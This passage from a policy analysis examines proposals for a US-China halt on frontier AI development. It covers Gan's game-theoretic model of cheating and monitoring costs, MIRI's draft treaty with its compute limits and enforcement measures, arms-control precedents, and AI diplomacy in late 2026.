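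In general, a state benefits from cheating when the gain exceeds the chance of detection times the loss from being detected. Here the gain is 1 (4 instead of 3) and the loss is 3 (1 instead of 4). Inspectors can miss some violations, but they have to catch enough of them early, and the other state has to be willing to respond.

### If the states fear the technology itself

So far, the two states fear only each other. Suppose they also believe AI could cause a catastrophe that would take 4 points from each of them, with a 20% chance if one state races and 40% if both do. A cheater who escapes detection can now expect 3.2 points, and two racing states can expect −0.6 each. Undetected cheating gains a state only 0.2 points over complying, and getting caught leaves it 3.8 points worse off than escaping detection. A detection chance of just over 5% is therefore enough to deter cheating.

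If the catastrophe is scored at −6 points, a state that cheats successfully can expect 2.8, less than the 3 it would get by complying, so neither state would cheat even if nobody were watching. Each might even halt alone. If its rival raced, it could expect −1.2 by staying out and −1.4 by joining in, because a second project would add to the danger. The claim that no state will stop alone therefore depends on the assumption that governments fear falling behind more than they fear the technology.

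The situation is worst when only one state is afraid. Suppose A puts the harm from a catastrophe at 6 points and B thinks there is no danger. Even if A discovers that B is cheating, A prefers waiting to racing. B therefore gets 4 points from cheating whether or not A detects it, so better inspections would not help. A would do better to convince B that the danger is real.

### Why an agreement could weaken over time

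Gan's full model adds the cost of monitoring and the passage of time. Both countries stop making their AI models more capable but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. They also keep installing chips, and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up sooner.

In the main example, a follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. This catch-up period is the response window, the time the leader has to discover the follower's project and restart its own.

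The payoffs resemble those of the simple game. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats undetected, it gets 3.2 and the country that complies gets 0.6. Undetected cheating raises a country's payoff by 0.7 and detection lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2, so the chance of detection must be at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%, to deter cheating.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring this takes. If inspectors discover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *mw* has to be about 0.383.

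Monitoring that makes *m* discoveries a month costs each country 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.0556 discoveries a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth.

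Gan tests several changes to this example, each made separately.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
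| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes a joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. The month 31.8 result comes from halving the monitoring cost without matched research. Adding matched research would not extend it, because the model's calculation stops at that month, when a cheater could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule at the end of the 36-month pause.

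### Which assumptions drive the result

The dates depend heavily on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence establishes what survival or strategic control is worth to a government, or what it would cost to raise the chance of detection, so the 18.9 months are not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last. The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable because it follows from the growth in compute. If an agreement also stopped the countries from adding chips, the window would no longer shrink for that reason.

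The model's standard for success is also low. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a state that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Even at the start, the most monitoring that both countries would pay for gives only a 49% chance of detecting the project within 12 months. Governments that considered a rival's breakthrough a mortal threat would probably want better odds before they signed.

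The model may, however, exaggerate the danger of being overtaken, because it counts the leader's position as lost once a cheater passes the frozen level. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first. In that case, cheating would matter only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disable the leader's computers.

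How long cooperation lasts also depends on how dangerous a race is thought to be. The main example gives a race a 40% chance of catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80% from the simulations instead, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to cheating, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the leader's threat to respond to be believable, and cooperation holds until month 10.4. If the risk is only 28%, the countries gain so little from stopping that cooperation ends almost immediately.

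An agreement would be harder to maintain between similar rivals, which complicates the case for export controls. In Gan's model, the follower catches up 12 months after the leader stops, or 14.9 months after if diffusion is halved. But Chinese developers might respond by doing more of their own research. If that replaced all the lost progress, so that diffusion supplied 41% of their progress instead of 81%, they would catch up in 7.6 months.

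The controls could also make China less willing to agree to a halt. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington combines warnings about AI's dangers with efforts to keep China behind, the more Beijing will regard American safety policy as part of those efforts. A Chinese government that thought so might refuse a joint halt even if it feared the technology, because stopping would keep it in second place.

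## An international agreement to halt, and how it would be enforced

The most detailed plan for a joint halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It is a draft treaty of 15 articles, with commentary. Every member would promise not to build superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and to stop anyone else from building it on its territory. People could keep using existing models.

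### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would lead the coalition, but the plan needs almost every other country too. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a competitor elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years.

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would register chips, coordinate inspections and define forbidden research, but either power could veto anything it did. Its director-general could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

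The two powers would also check each other directly. The technical body would have to give both of them all its information, and each would use its intelligence agencies to run its own verification programme. Scher and colleagues think both governments would insist on reaching their own conclusions.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Under the draft, Taiwan could promise to follow an AI agreement without formally joining. This is modelled on nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

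### The limits

The draft sets limits on training runs and on groups of chips, which it measures in H100-equivalents.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it in writing |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
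| Owning up to 16 H100-equivalents | Owners may keep the chips where they like |
| Owning a larger group of chips | The chips must be in a declared, monitored building |

The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. In the middle band, developers could use only training methods from an approved list.

The lower limit on further training exists because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many had published weights, which nobody can recall. A limit could still stop people from greatly improving those models, but it would be hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about ten weeks to reach 10²³. A small group could break the lower limit using chips that nobody monitors.

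Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips and move them into declared buildings. But under a timetable in the draft's appendix, registering the smallest groups would take until the second year. The slower timetable seems more realistic because small sites are hard to find.

The technical body would divide restricted research into work that could continue under monitoring and work that nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. The restrictions would also cover approaches other than machine learning if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

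The draft lets existing models keep running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, suggests that this is no longer true. An agreement signed now would also need to control what models do, which Scher and colleagues consider harder and more intrusive than controlling training.

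### From transparency to a full halt

The draft describes a possible six-stage route to the halt, without dates. First, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips, and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems.

Next, the two governments would set up secure lines between senior officials and warn each other before large training runs. Each year they would exchange confidential accounts of their most important AI systems, including what each system is for and where its data centres are. They would not have to reveal weights or algorithms.

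In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test inspection methods on each other. The full agreement would take effect in the fourth. Researchers would then use the halt to work on making superintelligence safe, and governments would prepare for problems such as unemployment. The world would build superintelligence only in the sixth stage.

The early stages would be useful even if the halt never came. A government that knows where its rival's data centres are, and hears about large training runs in advance, is less likely to mistake ordinary growth for a secret military project.

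### The enforcement ladder

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unconvincing, the first country could ask the council for a challenge inspection. The accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

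If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotaging AI projects through cyberattacks, seizing chips and, at the extreme, military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, countries would have to try other means first, such as trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

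A country could take protective action without the council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence or was about to try, and if its response was necessary and proportionate. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and under what conditions it would stop the attack, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

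The council's consensus rule would undermine much of this procedure. China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one of an American site. Either could also stop the council from finding it guilty or condemning an attack it had carried out. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The AI draft's formal procedure would bind every member except the two most likely to build superintelligence, which would have to rely on their own intelligence gathering and on threats to act alone.

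### States that stay out and members that cheat

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out of the agreement. They would also need permission to sell those countries other advanced chips, including the processors in phones and laptops. If that was not enough, members could stop outsiders from renting chips or using AI models online. A country that joined would get access to all of these under supervision.

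A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face protective actions if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms would discourage countries from stockpiling chips as members and then leaving, but they would also give a cautious government a reason not to join.

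The draft supplements its registers and inspections with intelligence gathering to catch members that cheat in secret. Members would promise not to hide sites from one another's satellites, and would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues accept that a secret project might still escape detection. Leaders who suspected one might have to choose between keeping to the halt and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

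### What inspectors could use now

According to Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections could begin immediately, and interviews and whistleblower programmes have strong precedents. Limiting the data connections between groups of chips would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.

Less intrusive methods are mostly not ready. One promising device is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could record the chip's memory or control which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The draft agreement relies on a more cautious estimate of two to five years for chip security that could resist covert cheating by a state, and reports no significant progress in the year after that estimate appeared.

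If the two sides wanted to test each other's models, they could use secure hardware to confirm that they were testing the right one. But they still might not be able to tell whether it was dangerous, because the science of testing is too immature.

Military and intelligence sites would be especially hard to inspect. The draft suggests giving foreign inspectors less access to them and relying more on automated checks, but those checks are not ready. Until they are, a government would have to let a rival's inspectors into its most secret data centres, switch those data centres off or ask the other side to trust it.

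Hidden sites remain the weakest point of enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that they concentrate on preventing the misuse of monitored chips, with fewer measures for stopping smuggling or finding undeclared chips.

### What arms control suggests

The draft borrows heavily from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Countries have accepted this close foreign monitoring of a valuable civilian industry for decades.

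These inspections sometimes missed secret work. Iraq belonged to the NPT in the 1980s, but it pursued a nuclear weapon while inspectors visited its declared sites. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved stronger inspection rules, which let inspectors look for undeclared material in countries that adopt them. A register of AI chips would have the same weakness if inspectors could visit only the data centres on it.

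India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is far fewer than many people once feared. But Scher and colleagues compare the creation of a single superintelligence to a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI agreement with the NPT's record would have failed. Their draft therefore goes further than the NPT and expressly authorises force.

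Countries can secretly break a ban that has no inspections, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention took effect in 1975 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but gave nobody the right to check compliance. The Soviet Union had helped negotiate it, yet secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business and employed tens of thousands of people.

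In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation but could not prove it. They learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the organisation had worked on biological weapons. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the following year.

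A large state project can therefore stay hidden for more than a decade even when thousands of people know about it. The case supports the draft's emphasis on inspections and asylum, since a defector exposed the programme and visits helped to confirm his account. But a government might wait years for the right person to defect, and a secret AI project could succeed much sooner.

Inspections worked better for missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories and could weigh vehicles and sometimes x-ray them. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Missiles are large and have no civilian use, whereas biological research has many. AI research is closer to biology, while AI chips fall somewhere between the two,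 because inspectors can count them but must still work out what they are being used for.

### Objections to the agreement

An attack on a data centre could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that force would be a last resort, and that stating the rules openly would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. They also think a government could shut down a data centre without harming many bystanders. Their precedents are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

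None of those attacks hit a country with nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, and neither could rely on a treaty to stop the other from retaliating for a strike on its main data centres. The attacker might also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that proved not to exist, and evidence about a secret training run could be even less certain. The draft makes mistakes more dangerous by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. This objection still holds, especially where the suspect is a nuclear power. Threats of force would be more believable against a smaller state, but so would threats of sanctions.

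The organisation enforcing the halt could also become too powerful. It would know where the world's AI chips were, approve training runs and help to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think an uncontrolled race is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence might gain power that nobody could challenge. They suggest keeping the organisation's authority narrow and its work transparent.

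The American and Chinese vetoes would greatly restrain the technical body, but they would leave the two governments with enormous power over everyone else. Together they could amend the agreement for all members without another country's consent, so India or France would have to open its data centres under rules that two foreign governments could rewrite. More seats on the council or a vote on amendments would reduce this problem but slow decisions. The objection therefore applies to this draft, but not necessarily to every agreement to halt.

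The halt also has no fixed end. Scher and colleagues say it might last decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence reliably follow human intentions. They would consider lifting it after safety researchers had built a record of success over several years, experts agreed on which methods worked, and governments had strong controls against misuse. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough.

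Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might not be safe to use. This is a good reason not to promise an early end to the halt. But the draft includes no test for deciding when the research has succeeded, and either power could keep the halt going indefinitely by refusing to relax it, which might appeal to a country that was behind in AI. Members could argue about this at review conferences every three years, but the conferences would have no power to change it.

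A long halt would also have to hold as computing power grew, and in Gan's model that growth weakens cooperation. The draft partly deals with this by letting the council cap the number of AI chips made each year.

The hardest objection to answer is that the major powers will not sign. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade them. But a leader can accept that figure and still believe a rival would cheat. The United States would also lose its lead under the agreement, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The NPT was easier for the great powers to accept because it let them keep their weapons, whereas this agreement would make the two leading countries stop first.

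For now, this last objection is enough to rule out the full agreement. It is much weaker against the early stages, which place little burden on either country and require neither to stop anything.

### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

Governments discussed AI safety intensively in the autumn of 2026, but none of the main initiatives included a halt. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

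The Paris Call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with executives from ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta were not among them.

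The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Dutch government (Government.nl, 2026), has the stated aim of laying the foundations for "safe adoption". The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the declaration set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). President Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government had signed, and proposed making the declaration's principles a condition of access to markets, which would give companies a financial reason to comply.

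António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further on 23 November at a summit in Barbados. He urged countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. Guterres said the aim was "not to stop innovation or spread fear", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also said that AI must not develop faster than people's capacity to control its safety. If governments took that literally, it could justify a slowdown.

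The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Such methods could later help enforce a stricter agreement. But Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to keep up the pressure.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: that people can detect and correct AI that goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts check their work, and that AI serves the public good. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but did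 not propose a limit on training.

Washington was less receptive to international control. In September President Trump had brought together AI executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). He had also played down the danger that month, CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) reported.

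Talks between the United States and China have dealt with narrower subjects, which do not require either country to limit the models it trains. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chengdu talks of July 2026 concerned the distillation of American models. Advance notice of large training runs, which is part of the draft's second stage, would be a realistic next step because the two governments could exchange it without admitting inspectors.
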